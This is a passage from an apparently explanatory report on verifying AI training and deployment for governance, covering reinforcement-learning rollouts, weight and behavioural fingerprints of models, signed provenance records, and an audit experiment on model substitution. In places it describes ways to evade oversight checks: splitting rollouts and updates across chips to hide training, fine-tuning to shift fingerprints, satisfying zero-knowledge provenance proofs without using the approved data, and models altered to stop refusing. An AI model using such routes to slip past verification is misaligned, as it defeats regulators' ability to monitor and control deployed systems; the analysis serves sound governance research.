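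Their expectation may turn out to be wrong. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the way some models route each word through a few of many sub-networks. Fine enough measurements might therefore reveal the subject of a query, but the method would then lose the secrecy that made it attractive.

To enforce rules about content, Scher and Thiergart propose a separate program that reads all inputs and outputs and reports only whether they are permitted. They think a ban on anything to do with cybersecurity would be easier to enforce this way than a ban on attacks, since the same text can serve attack or defence. At the benefits agency, even a program that made no mistakes would find the same applications and the same draft refusals in both offices.

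### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning, now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better ones more likely. Generating rollouts is inference because the weights don't change until the update.

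Rollouts make up most of the work in reinforcement learning. *SortedRL* (2026), which describes a method for speeding them up, puts them at 70% of the computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens. For a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights, one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which rollouts take roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90% of the time per training step.

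Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and they did not record reinforcement learning. If chips spend 90% of a long reinforcement learning step generating rollouts, a five-second recording at a random moment would show only inference about nine times in ten. Continuous measurement would eventually catch the update if the same chips perform it. But a developer who generates rollouts on one group of chips and updates the weights on another would leave no updates to detect on the first group. Those chips would still need to receive new weights from time to time, which might reveal their role in training to an inspector who monitors the cables.

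Kimpson and colleagues' meter detects a cycle of roughly one second, and they exclude runs with a different rhythm or none. The update phase of a reinforcement learning step may still show that cycle, but the long stretches of text generation between updates may not. Limits on traffic have the same weakness. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart anticipated that training might come to consist largely of inference. They had synthetic training texts in mind, and conceded that their limits would not prevent the inference.

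Reinforcement learning also complicates Shavit's transcripts. The Prover can store the rollouts as training data afterwards, but it cannot commit to them before the run because the model generates them during training. A Verifier can repeat an update to confirm how the recorded rollouts changed the weights, but would also have to repeat some of the inference to confirm that the model generated them.

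An answer to a customer and a rollout can come from the same computation. The answer becomes part of training only if someone later scores it and uses it in an update. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, engineers who speed up inference for customers need to check only that it is faster, but for rollouts they may also have to check that the model's answers still follow the same probabilities, because the update assumes that they do. A sensor that records only the generation of text cannot show whether the text is for a customer or for training, or whether a draft refusal will go to an official or take effect directly.

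Researchers have begun to treat the blurring line between training and inference as a policy problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found that most of the mechanisms it covers are designed for training, and warned that the line may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. Chips that can only do inference would restore the boundary in hardware. But MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, notes that today's specialised inference chips were not designed to prevent training, and that a determined state might use them for it anyway. If most of the work in training is inference, inference-only chips could also do that part legally.

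*Beyond Training* (September 2026) assembles twenty mechanisms that apply to inference rather than training. Commercial platforms already have many of the necessary parts, but these cover less as operators become more capable and less cooperative, or run models on their own machines. Shavit accepted this gap in 2023 by leaving copied weights on consumer hardware outside the scheme. MIRI suggests that a Verifier might still be able to monitor every copy of a model if its weights never leave a few well-guarded data centres. This is no longer possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

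## Weight fingerprints: recognising a model and its descendants

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can keep track of all the copies. But a Verifier who finds a model on someone's machine or behind a website may still be able to identify it or the model it descends from. Researchers developed most of these methods to help companies catch people who reuse their models without permission. A regulator could use the same methods to check whether an agency runs a descendant of a banned model.

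### Why an exact hash is not enough

The simplest check is to compare the hash of the suspect weights file with that of the original. This identifies exact copies, but it cannot distinguish a lightly adapted copy from a model that another company trained from scratch.

People often alter published weights, usually for ordinary reasons. They fine-tune a model for a new task, or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They may also prune it by deleting the parts that matter least, or merge it with other models by combining their weights. After any of these changes, the hash no longer matches. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or answers that these changes barely affect but that differs between models with separate origins. Resemblance is a matter of degree, so the Verifier has to set a threshold for a match,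 and may miss a descendant or link two unrelated models.

### A fingerprint from the weights

Language models consist of many similar layers. A typical layer includes an attention step, which determines how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W_Q, to get a "query", and by another matrix, W_K, to get a "key". The influence of one word on another depends on the product of a query and a key.

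Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, derive a fingerprint from these two matrices. Comparing them number by number would not work, because it is possible to rewrite both without changing the model's answers. If the model multiplies a query weight of 2 by a key weight of 6, for example, replacing them with 4 and 3 still gives 12. The order of the numbers in each word's list is also arbitrary, so someone can shuffle it, provided they shuffle the rest of the model to match. In general, the matrices can become

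W_Q → P W_Q C and W_K → P W_K (C⁻¹)ᵀ

where P is a shuffle, C is any matrix that has an inverse, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. SELF therefore uses two products of the matrices:

X = W_Q W_Kᵀ and Y = W_Qᵀ W_K

After the rewriting, these become

X → P X Pᵀ and Y → Cᵀ Y (Cᵀ)⁻¹

C cancels out of X, and P cancels out of Y. The shuffle that remains in X does not affect its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1, and keeps them after a shuffle puts the 1 before the 3. The C that remains in Y does not affect its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged.

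Fine-tuning does change X and Y, but a small change to a matrix moves its singular values only a little:

|σᵢ(X + E) − σᵢ(X)| ≤ ‖E‖

Here σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value, E is the change, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. The corresponding limit for eigenvalues is much looser, but in the models Zhang and colleagues measured, the eigenvalues moved far less than that limit allows.

To compute the fingerprint, the Verifier takes the 256 largest singular values of X and the 256 largest eigenvalues of Y in each of the first eight layers. Scaling each list so that its squares add up to 1 leaves 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and SELF counts the models as related if it is below 24. These are some distances from Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta published in 2023:

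| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | quantised | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | fine-tuned for conversation | 0.82 |
| CodeLlama 7B | trained on 500 billion more tokens | 12.66 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | pruned to 1.3 billion weights, not yet retrained | 23.25 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | unrelated | 34.53 |
| OPT 6.7B | unrelated | 108.39 |

The heavily pruned model only just passes. On a larger benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 97.9% of the related ones. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on this benchmark, so results on new models may be slightly worse. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of another model's weights. The researchers also trained copies of Llama 2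 specifically to change the fingerprint, and the copies lost much of their ability while the distance was still below 17.

SELF traces inherited weights, but a model can also learn from another model's outputs. FuseLLM 7B started from Llama 2 and then learned from the outputs of OpenLlama 2 and MPT. Its distance from Llama 2 is 0.44, but its distances from OpenLlama 2 and MPT are 56 and 45. These large distances give no sign that it learned from either model, so a Verifier needs other evidence to find out which models' outputs a model learned from.

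### Fingerprints from internal activations

A Verifier can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of its weights. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. For each layer, they average the activations at the last token over about 5,000 harmful prompts and subtract the corresponding average over 5,000 harmless ones. The direction of the difference is the layer's refusal vector. The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

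In tests with seven base models, quantised, fine-tuned and merged descendants had a similarity of at least 0.67 to their ancestor, while independently trained models stayed within about 0.03 of zero. The method identified the right family for each of 76 descendants from six model families. Pruning lowered similarity more, and a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its siblings. Two models whose safety training had been removed scored about 0.5. That is far above the level of unrelated models, so a score in this range may indicate tampering as well as descent.

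Xu and Sheng also condense the fingerprint into 512 bits with a hash that, unlike an exact hash, gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the fingerprint vector lies on, so two vectors that point in nearly the same direction share most of their bits. They suggest that a developer could publish this hash with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the real weights, but they have not built such a system.

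Models can have similar activations without sharing an ancestor. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier methods that compare activations directly. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they wrongly linked 100%, 98% and 71% of 672 pairs of unrelated models. Part of the problem was the similarity measure, which is badly biased when models have many activations and the test has few inputs. With 200 inputs and 8,192 activations, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A corrected version gave 0.001, but it still gave seven independently trained models an average similarity of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training had apparently made the models more alike, probably because developers use similar texts and goals.

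Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, records how much each layer changes the activations, not the activations themselves. It made no errors on 98 related pairs and the same 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from 56 models. Two older methods that compare weights also linked no unrelated pairs, but they missed 6 to 8% of the related ones.

REEF, one of the three methods that failed this test, had identified the right family every time in Xu and Sheng's comparison. The results are compatible because Xu and Sheng asked which of six families was closest, and the true one was always on the list. A method can pass such a test even if it gives unrelated models high scores, as long as the true ancestor scores higher. But if the ancestor is missing from the list, the closest candidate may be unrelated to the suspect model.

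### Fingerprints from answers alone

Many models are available only through a website or an API, so the Verifier can ask them questions but cannot inspect their weights. For these models, *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Two good models will both get many answers right, but unrelated models are less likely to choose the same wrong option. The method is named after the family trees that scholars draw for old manuscripts, using shared variants to work out which copy came from which.

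The Verifier starts with 3,000 questions from a public test called MMLU and puts each to the source model four times, with the four options in a different order each time. A question qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The source model chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the orders.
- On average, it gives this option at least as much probability as the best alternative.
- An unrelated model chooses this option less than half the time.

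From these, the Verifier selects the 40 questions on which the source model is most confident of its mistake and the unrelated model rarely shares it. The suspect model then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is

A = (answers that match the source model's choice) / 160

In one example, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a model's descendant from an unrelated model. With 40 random questions, an instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the original on 32, and an unrelated Qwen model agreed with it on 21. With the selected questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

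In the main test, Zhang, Safronov and Martin compared each of 14 source models with the other 55 models in a pool that included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions (distilled models are trained on another model's answers). Of the 770 pairs, 98 were related. With a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones, and the best of four rival methods found 19.4%. The rival methods did poorly because some models expect a chat format and others plain text. When every model received plain text, the best rival found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%.

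Even a false-alarm rate of 1% matters if descendants are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 services, of which ten run a descendant of a banned model. At these rates, it would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than half of the matches would be false. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against accusing anyone on the basis of a score alone.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, needs even less from the suspect: one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at being random, each in its own way. Over 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, which gives 40 distributions of answers per model, and measured the difference between two distributions p and q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

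JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always answers "heads" to a coin flip and another answers "heads" half the time, their divergence is 0.31.

Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for about $34, mainly to find out whether such answers could show if a service runs the model it advertises. When the threshold for recognising a particular model was set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, the error rate was 7.3%. Descent was harder to establish. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One model that Nvidia documents as descended from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy further training can overwrite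 the traces of a model's origin.

### Provenance sets

None of the thresholds discussed so far comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that does. It starts with a list of candidate ancestors, rather than judging one pair of models at a time, and returns a smaller set that is meant to contain all the true ancestors, since a model can have several, such as a parent and a grandparent.

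The Verifier sends the same N prompts to the suspect model and to every candidate. For each prompt, the distance between the suspect and a candidate is a number from 0 to 1. In the simplest version it is 0 if both models continue the text with the same token and 1 if they don't. The Verifier averages each candidate's distances and calculates

tᵢ = (average distance of candidate i − average distance of all candidates) / standard error

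A strongly negative t means the candidate is unusually close to the suspect. To find out whether the lowest t could be due to chance, the Verifier randomly reassigns the distances for each prompt among the candidates, recalculates the lowest t, and repeats this 1,000 times. If at most a share α of the reshuffled results, say 5%, are as low as the real one, the Verifier moves the closest candidate from the list to the provenance set. It then repeats the test on the remaining candidates until the closest one fails.

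Suppose five candidates have average distances of 0.30, 0.52, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The procedure would probably select the candidate at 0.30 in the first round and the one at 0.52 in the second. The other three are about equally far away, so it would then stop with two models in the set.

If M* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and M̂ is the set that the procedure returns, the guarantee is

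lim (N → ∞) Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

It bounds the chance of missing any true ancestor, but does not by itself limit how many unrelated models end up in the set. To limit that number, Qiu and colleagues must also assume that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by some fixed margin. The chance that the set contains anything other than the true ancestors then shrinks exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

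Some of the conditions are easy to meet. The Verifier has to draw the prompts independently, and two equally distant candidates must not behave identically on every prompt. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many prompts, and in the experiments, coverage could fall below the guaranteed level when there were too few. Results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors.

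The proof's most consequential assumption is that it defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance to the suspect. This equates descent with similarity, but the most similar models are not always ancestors. Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that similarity falls with each generation, so a grandparent is normally further away than a parent and, strictly speaking, outside the proof. Nvidia's Llama descendant would also violate the assumption under Bruckner's distances, which place it closest to models in the wrong family. The guarantee would then cover the most similar models, whether or not they were ancestors.

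The procedure worked well on models whose publishers had stated their origin. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with up to about 3 billion weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set the procedure returned contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

### What a perfect match proves

A hostile host can defeat many fingerprints, but suppose one found every descendant, never linked unrelated models, and withstood every attempt at evasion. If the benefits agency had fine-tuned a published model, the Verifier could then identify that model, even if the agency had kept no training records. That would be useful if the published model had a known fault, which the agency's version might have inherited. A fingerprint based on answers would also show that a descendant of that model is answering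 queries at a particular address today, which neither a proof-of-learning nor a training transcript can show.

The Verifier would get the same match from office A, where officials decide, as from office B, where drafts take effect by default. The two offices' models have identical hashes, singular values and refusal vectors. They would also make the same mistakes on Stemma's 40 questions, because a model's answers don't depend on what the agency does with a draft.

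A good fingerprint has to be insensitive to how a model is deployed, or it would fail to recognise the model in a new setting. Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested this by running seven models in eleven additional configurations each. They changed the sampling settings, added retrieved passages to the questions, and wrote system prompts that told the model to be a teacher or to imitate Stephen Hawking. Stemma still found 93.5% of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of the unrelated ones. This insensitivity is useful for tracing descent, but it means a match gives a Verifier very little information about the configuration, let alone about who makes the decisions.

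A single model can also have many descendants. Qiu and colleagues' collection alone includes 28 derived from one small Qwen model, and anyone who downloads one can use it for many purposes. If a hospital used one to tidy up its notes and a lender used the same one to reject loan applications, the fingerprint test would give the same match for both.

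## Provenance records: signed statements of a model's origin

A fingerprint is useful when a model comes without reliable documentation. A developer can provide this documentation by publishing a provenance record, a signed statement of where the model came from and what its makers did to it. Recipients can then check whether the record matches the file exactly, instead of using statistics to judge how similar two models are.

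The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim can be about anything else, such as a test score. Every claim also names the person or organisation making it. Recipients decide whether they trust that signer, check the signature, and then believe the claim. If they discover that the signer lied, they can only stop trusting the signer. In proof-of-learning, by contrast, the Verifier repeats part of the training.

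### From dataset to download

Suppose a ministry has 200,000 anonymised benefit decisions. A software company fine-tunes a published language model on them and uploads the result to a model hub such as Hugging Face. The benefits agency then downloads it.

The ministry can sign the dataset using a method described in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard from the London firm CyberSecAI. The ministry hashes each decision, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a particular decision was in the dataset, the ministry needs to reveal only about 18 hashes and none of the other decisions.

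Next, the company signs a statement about the training. In Sharif's draft, this statement contains hashes of the new weights and of the ministry's statement, so a recipient can follow the references back to the data and check each signature along the way. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a malicious insider could alter the weights in between.

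For the published files there is a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, a model is a collection of related files, so OMS covers them all with one signature. The signing program hashes every file, lists the names and hashes, and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged. A shortened list, with invented hashes, might look like this:

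| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | first half of the weights | 9c41… |
| weights-2 | second half of the weights | e07b… |
| config | number and size of the layers | 52d8… |
| tokenizer | rules for cutting text into tokens | b3f6… |

The format can hold more information, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add the sources of the training data, the hardware used and details of compliance with regulations.

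The company could sign with a private key that it keeps for years, but anyone who stole the key could sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative. The training software proves its identity through an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature also goes into a public log that only allows additions, so if a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry by checking the log.

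A model hub can check a model's signature on upload or create one itself. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. This signature shows which account a model came from, so a fake "Meta" account can't pass for the real one, but it isn't evidence of how the model was trained. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

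Finally, the agency downloads the files and runs a verification program. The instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describe checking whether the signature is valid and whether freshly computed hashes of the files match the signed list. The agency also has to tell the program whose signature it expects. Otherwise, an attacker could alter a model, sign it under another name and pass both checks. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, though it still calls the signing feature experimental. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model, not just after the download.

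If the agency quantises the model, the company's signature no longer covers the weights. Whoever quantised the model has to sign a new statement that refers to the old one. Under Sharif's draft, the new statement would include the rounding error in each layer, since an unusually large error could be a sign of tampering.

### Replacing the company's word with a proof

Training is the least certain link in this chain, because the agency has only the company's word that it used the ministry's data. Repeating the training would show whether it did, but the ministry may not be allowed to share the data. Two methods from 2025 use zero-knowledge proofs instead.

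Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, want to show a user that an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. Their main example is a hospital that approves the use of its patient records. Applied to the benefits model, the method begins with the ministry signing a description of its dataset, which includes the root of a Merkle tree. The company fine-tunes the model and calculates how much the weights in each layer j have changed:

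ΔWⱼ = Wⱼ − W₀ⱼ

Here W₀ⱼ stands for the original weights and Wⱼ for the new ones. The company then derives a list of random-looking numbers vⱼ from secret values that belong to its commitments to the ministry's description and signature. It multiplies each weight change by the corresponding number and adds up the results:

Bⱼ = ⟨ΔWⱼ, vⱼ⟩

If three weights changed by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the numbers were 3, 5 and 2, B would be 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9. In practice, the numbers come from such a large range that two different sets of changes would almost never give the same B.

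For each answer, the company proves that the ministry's signature is valid, that it calculated every B correctly, and that the changes are the difference between the two models. It also proves that it correctly computed a hash linking the dataset's description to the user's question and the answer. This stops anyone from reusing an old proof for a new answer.

The proof is quick because it skips the training steps. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, on 800 medical questions. On a laptop, a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds to produce and 1.06 seconds to check, and a proof for 8 layers took 0.84 and 0.43 seconds. However, the same paper lists a proof production time of 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems and does not explain the difference. It also reports the same 0.84 seconds for a separate test with 800,000 weights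 per dataset, so the fast figures may not cover all 8 billion weights.

Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the approved data, but none of the statements in the proof is about training. A company could obtain the ministry's signed description, train on something else, calculate the changes in its model's weights and multiply them by the right numbers, and all the statements would be true. The security proof rules out forged signatures and false calculations, but this procedure uses neither. The hash also does not show that the model computed the answer from the question. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with proofs of training and of inference, which would close both gaps but bring back much of the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

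*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that proves the training steps. The developer first commits to a list of the data sources, their licences and how it prepared them, and to quotas for each pass through the data. A quota might limit one source to a tenth of the examples. The proof then shows that the developer produced the released model by running the declared training program on a public starting model with the committed data, and that the training kept to the quotas. The developer can draw the batches in a way that hides which examples it used at each step.

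To make this practical, the method covers only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which make the model 2 to 3% worse at predicting text by a standard measure. Proving one training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The method combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a recipient can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

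The "policy" this method enforces applies to training data. It can keep unlicensed texts out of a model if the licence labels in the committed list are correct. The proof cannot cover a rule that only officials may refuse a benefit, because no training step depends on that rule.

### Which model is on which chip

Signatures and proofs of training describe a model regardless of where it is. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sketches three mechanisms that would connect such records to particular hardware.

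A model registry is a database with an entry for each model. An entry could contain the model's fingerprint, its creator, the tests it has undergone and their results, and the total computation used to produce it, including that of any earlier models it builds on. An inspector who later finds the model could look up whether anyone had tested it.

Model fingerprint attestation would show that a registered model is currently in a particular chip's memory. In a simple version, the chip signs a statement saying so with its built-in key. Because an owner might extract the key, Harack and colleagues also suggest a timing test. The Verifier sends a random challenge that a chip can answer only by calculating with the model's weights, and allows perhaps 50 milliseconds for a reply. A chip running a different model would first have to load the right one, which takes seconds at least. A neutral computing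 cluster with a copy of the model checks the answers afterwards. The Verifier doesn't know the right answer when it sends the challenge, so a Prover can't find it by reading the Verifier's messages.

A Prover could still keep one chip loaded with the declared model and use it to answer challenges sent to another chip. The Verifier can prevent this by challenging all declared chips at once, though this would briefly slow the Prover's whole system. Harack and colleagues leave the design of a suitable challenge to future work. It would have to be hard to shortcut but light enough not to disrupt the chip's normal work.

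Attestation covers a single moment. A model tenancy ledger would cover a longer period, because the chip would record the fingerprint of every model loaded into its memory and the time it was loaded, in storage that survives a loss of power. An inspector could read the list on site or request it remotely. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anything other than the chip's private key could secure the ledger. They suggest that very frequent challenges from a neutral system might serve the same purpose, since they would leave no time to run another model at scale.

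These records give more information about deployment than any others discussed so far. Shavit's snapshots would allow a rough estimate of how long a model was on a chip, but a ledger would record when models were loaded. If the benefits agency had promised to use only a tested model, an inspector could check that promise on every chip that has a ledger. The ledger would not show what anyone asked the model or what happened to its answers.

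### Where the record stops

Suppose all these records exist and are true. The Verifier knows which data the company used, how it trained the model, who published it, and when the agency loaded it onto which chips. The agency then decides that office A should work like office B. An administrator changes a setting in the case-handling software, and from then on a draft refusal takes effect unless an official objects in time.

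This change doesn't touch any of the model's files, so the verification program still reports success. The ledger gains no new entry because nobody has reloaded the model. OMS builds on a general format for signed statements, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* says this format matches files purely by their hashes. The signature would also stay valid if the agency rewrote the system prompt or gave the model access to the payment system.

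A few settings are distributed with a model. Developers often include a file of default sampling settings, which an OMS signature can cover, but an operator can normally override these defaults in each request without editing the file. A developer could also sign a property claim that the model is approved only for drafting. Both offices would receive the same claim with the same files, and office B could ignore it. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves the system around the model to the organisation that uses it, which remains responsible for meeting the relevant governance standards.

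Some proposals do extend the record into deployment. Sharif's draft has a signed deployment record and a signature on every answer. According to the abstract, each output is linked to the "deployment configuration", but the deployment record lists only the model, its weights, the signing key, the hardware and some administrative details, with no field for the system prompt, the tools or the approval rules. Harack and colleagues mention a more inclusive option, hardware that runs at full power only with a licence for a particular "inference plan", which could be a commitment to the complete package of code and settings needed for inference. Changing a system prompt in that package would then require a new licence. The approval rule, however, would probably be in the case-handling software, which doesn't need an AI chip.

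A record that also covered the case-handling software could distinguish the two offices. The agency would sign a list of hashes of the system prompt, the tool permissions and the approval rule, and sign a new list after every change. Office A's rule would be to wait for an official's decision, and office B's would be to proceed when the time for objections runs out. The Verifier could see this difference and when office A changed its procedure. The Verifier would still need evidence that the running software uses the signed settings, which hardware attestation might supply.

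Such a record would show who, according to the software, has the authority to decide. It would remain valid even if the officials in office A began entering every draft without reading it.

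## An experiment with one model in nine configurations

A new system prompt leaves the signatures on the benefits agency's model valid, but it may greatly change the model's behaviour. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a new system prompt changes a model's behaviour, although their main aim was to help customers find out whether a paid service runs the model it advertises.

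The services in their study sell coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs a developer's code. The price depends mostly on the advertised model, so a provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Lu and colleagues cite measurements showing such substitutions at commercial resellers. Customers have no access to the weights and cannot force the provider to cooperate with more thorough checks, but they can give the service tasks and compare its behaviour with the genuine model's.

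### Nine legitimate ways to run Qwen3.5-27B

Lu and colleagues played the part of an honest provider of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that Alibaba has published. They ran it in nine configurations, which they took from the developer's documentation and from common practice:

- the default settings
- the developer's recommended sampling settings for reasoning, which include a penalty on words that the answer already contains
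- reasoning switched off, with either of two recommended groups of sampling settings
- an added system prompt, either a general one or one that gives the model a role
- added notes about the customer's project
- weights rounded to 8-bit numbers, either by the provider's own software or in the developer's official 8-bit version

Seven of the nine configurations have identical weights. The two 8-bit configurations alter the weights slightly, but Lu and colleagues count them as legitimate, while they count the developer's official 4-bit version as a substitute. The provider and its customers must decide which changes to count as substitution.

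### Six tests and their false accusations

They then ran six existing tests on these honest services. In all six, the auditor first collects answers from the genuine model in a single reference configuration, then puts the same questions to the service and rejects the provider's claim if the answers differ too much. The table shows how often each test rejected an honest service, averaged over the nine configurations, and how often it detected a substitute. The substitutes ranged from altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B to models from other developers.

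| Test | What the auditor compares | Honest services rejected | Substitutes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | continuations of Wikipedia passages | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| LLMmap | answers to eight specially written queries | 48.1% | 30.0% |
| RUT | how probable the answers are under the genuine weights | 70.4% | 97.5% |
| KBF | repeatable mistakes at the edge of the model's knowledge | 18.6% | 52.5% |
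| IRIS | attempts to produce random sequences | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| AgentProv | choices between tools that do the same job | 50.9% | 96.2% |

RUT and AgentProv caught nearly all the substitutes but also rejected more than half of the honest services. LLMmap rejected honest services more often than it did substitutes.

MET, RUT and IRIS rejected every audit of a service with reasoning switched off. Two of the nine configurations have reasoning off, which is enough to account for all the false accusations by MET and IRIS. KBF rejected fewer of those audits, but it rejected 67.5% of the audits with the recommended settings for reasoning.

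Some test designers had already seen part of the problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that system prompts added by an honest provider can lead to false accusations in text-based tests. Their test therefore uses the model's choice of tools, and they report a false accusation rate of 7% when the provider adds a prompt. Lu and colleagues' figure is much higher, but it comes from their own reimplementation of the test and also covers other kinds of change. Other designers still evaluate their tests in one configuration. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which presents a test for resellers, counts an accusation as false only if the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration.

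The tests that rejected these services correctly detected that they behaved differently from the reference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who introduced RUT in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted to detect rounded weights and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as well as swapped models. A regulator who had approved one exact configuration might also want to know when someone turns reasoning off, but could not tell from a rejection whether the provider had changed a setting or replaced the model.

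### Settings compared with altered weights

To compare the two kinds of change, Lu and colleagues gave each service a batch of coding tasks and scored how the agent went about them. The scores cover how it moved between inspecting, editing and testing the code, how many calls it made to the model, how much it wrote per call, and how probable its words were under the genuine weights. For each score, the distance from the default configuration is

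separation = |average for the service − average for the default| / standard error

The standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task in the default configuration, and the average for a batch usually differs from this by about 2. A service that averages 30 calls differs by 10, which is a separation of 5. The comparison uses the score with the largest separation. A service compared with its own configuration has a separation of about 1.

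The median separation from the default was between 4.6 and 13.5 for three of the permitted configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered versions of the weights. These three permitted configurations are apparently the one with the recommended settings for reasoning and the two with reasoning off, since a plot of all the batches shows them far from the default and the others overlapping with it. If so, all three use the same weights as the default.

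The altered versions were the official 4-bit model, an edited model meant to preserve the original's behaviour, and a model modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. An exact hash would detect each one. But in their coding work, they resembled the default more closely than the genuine model did with its reasoning switched off.

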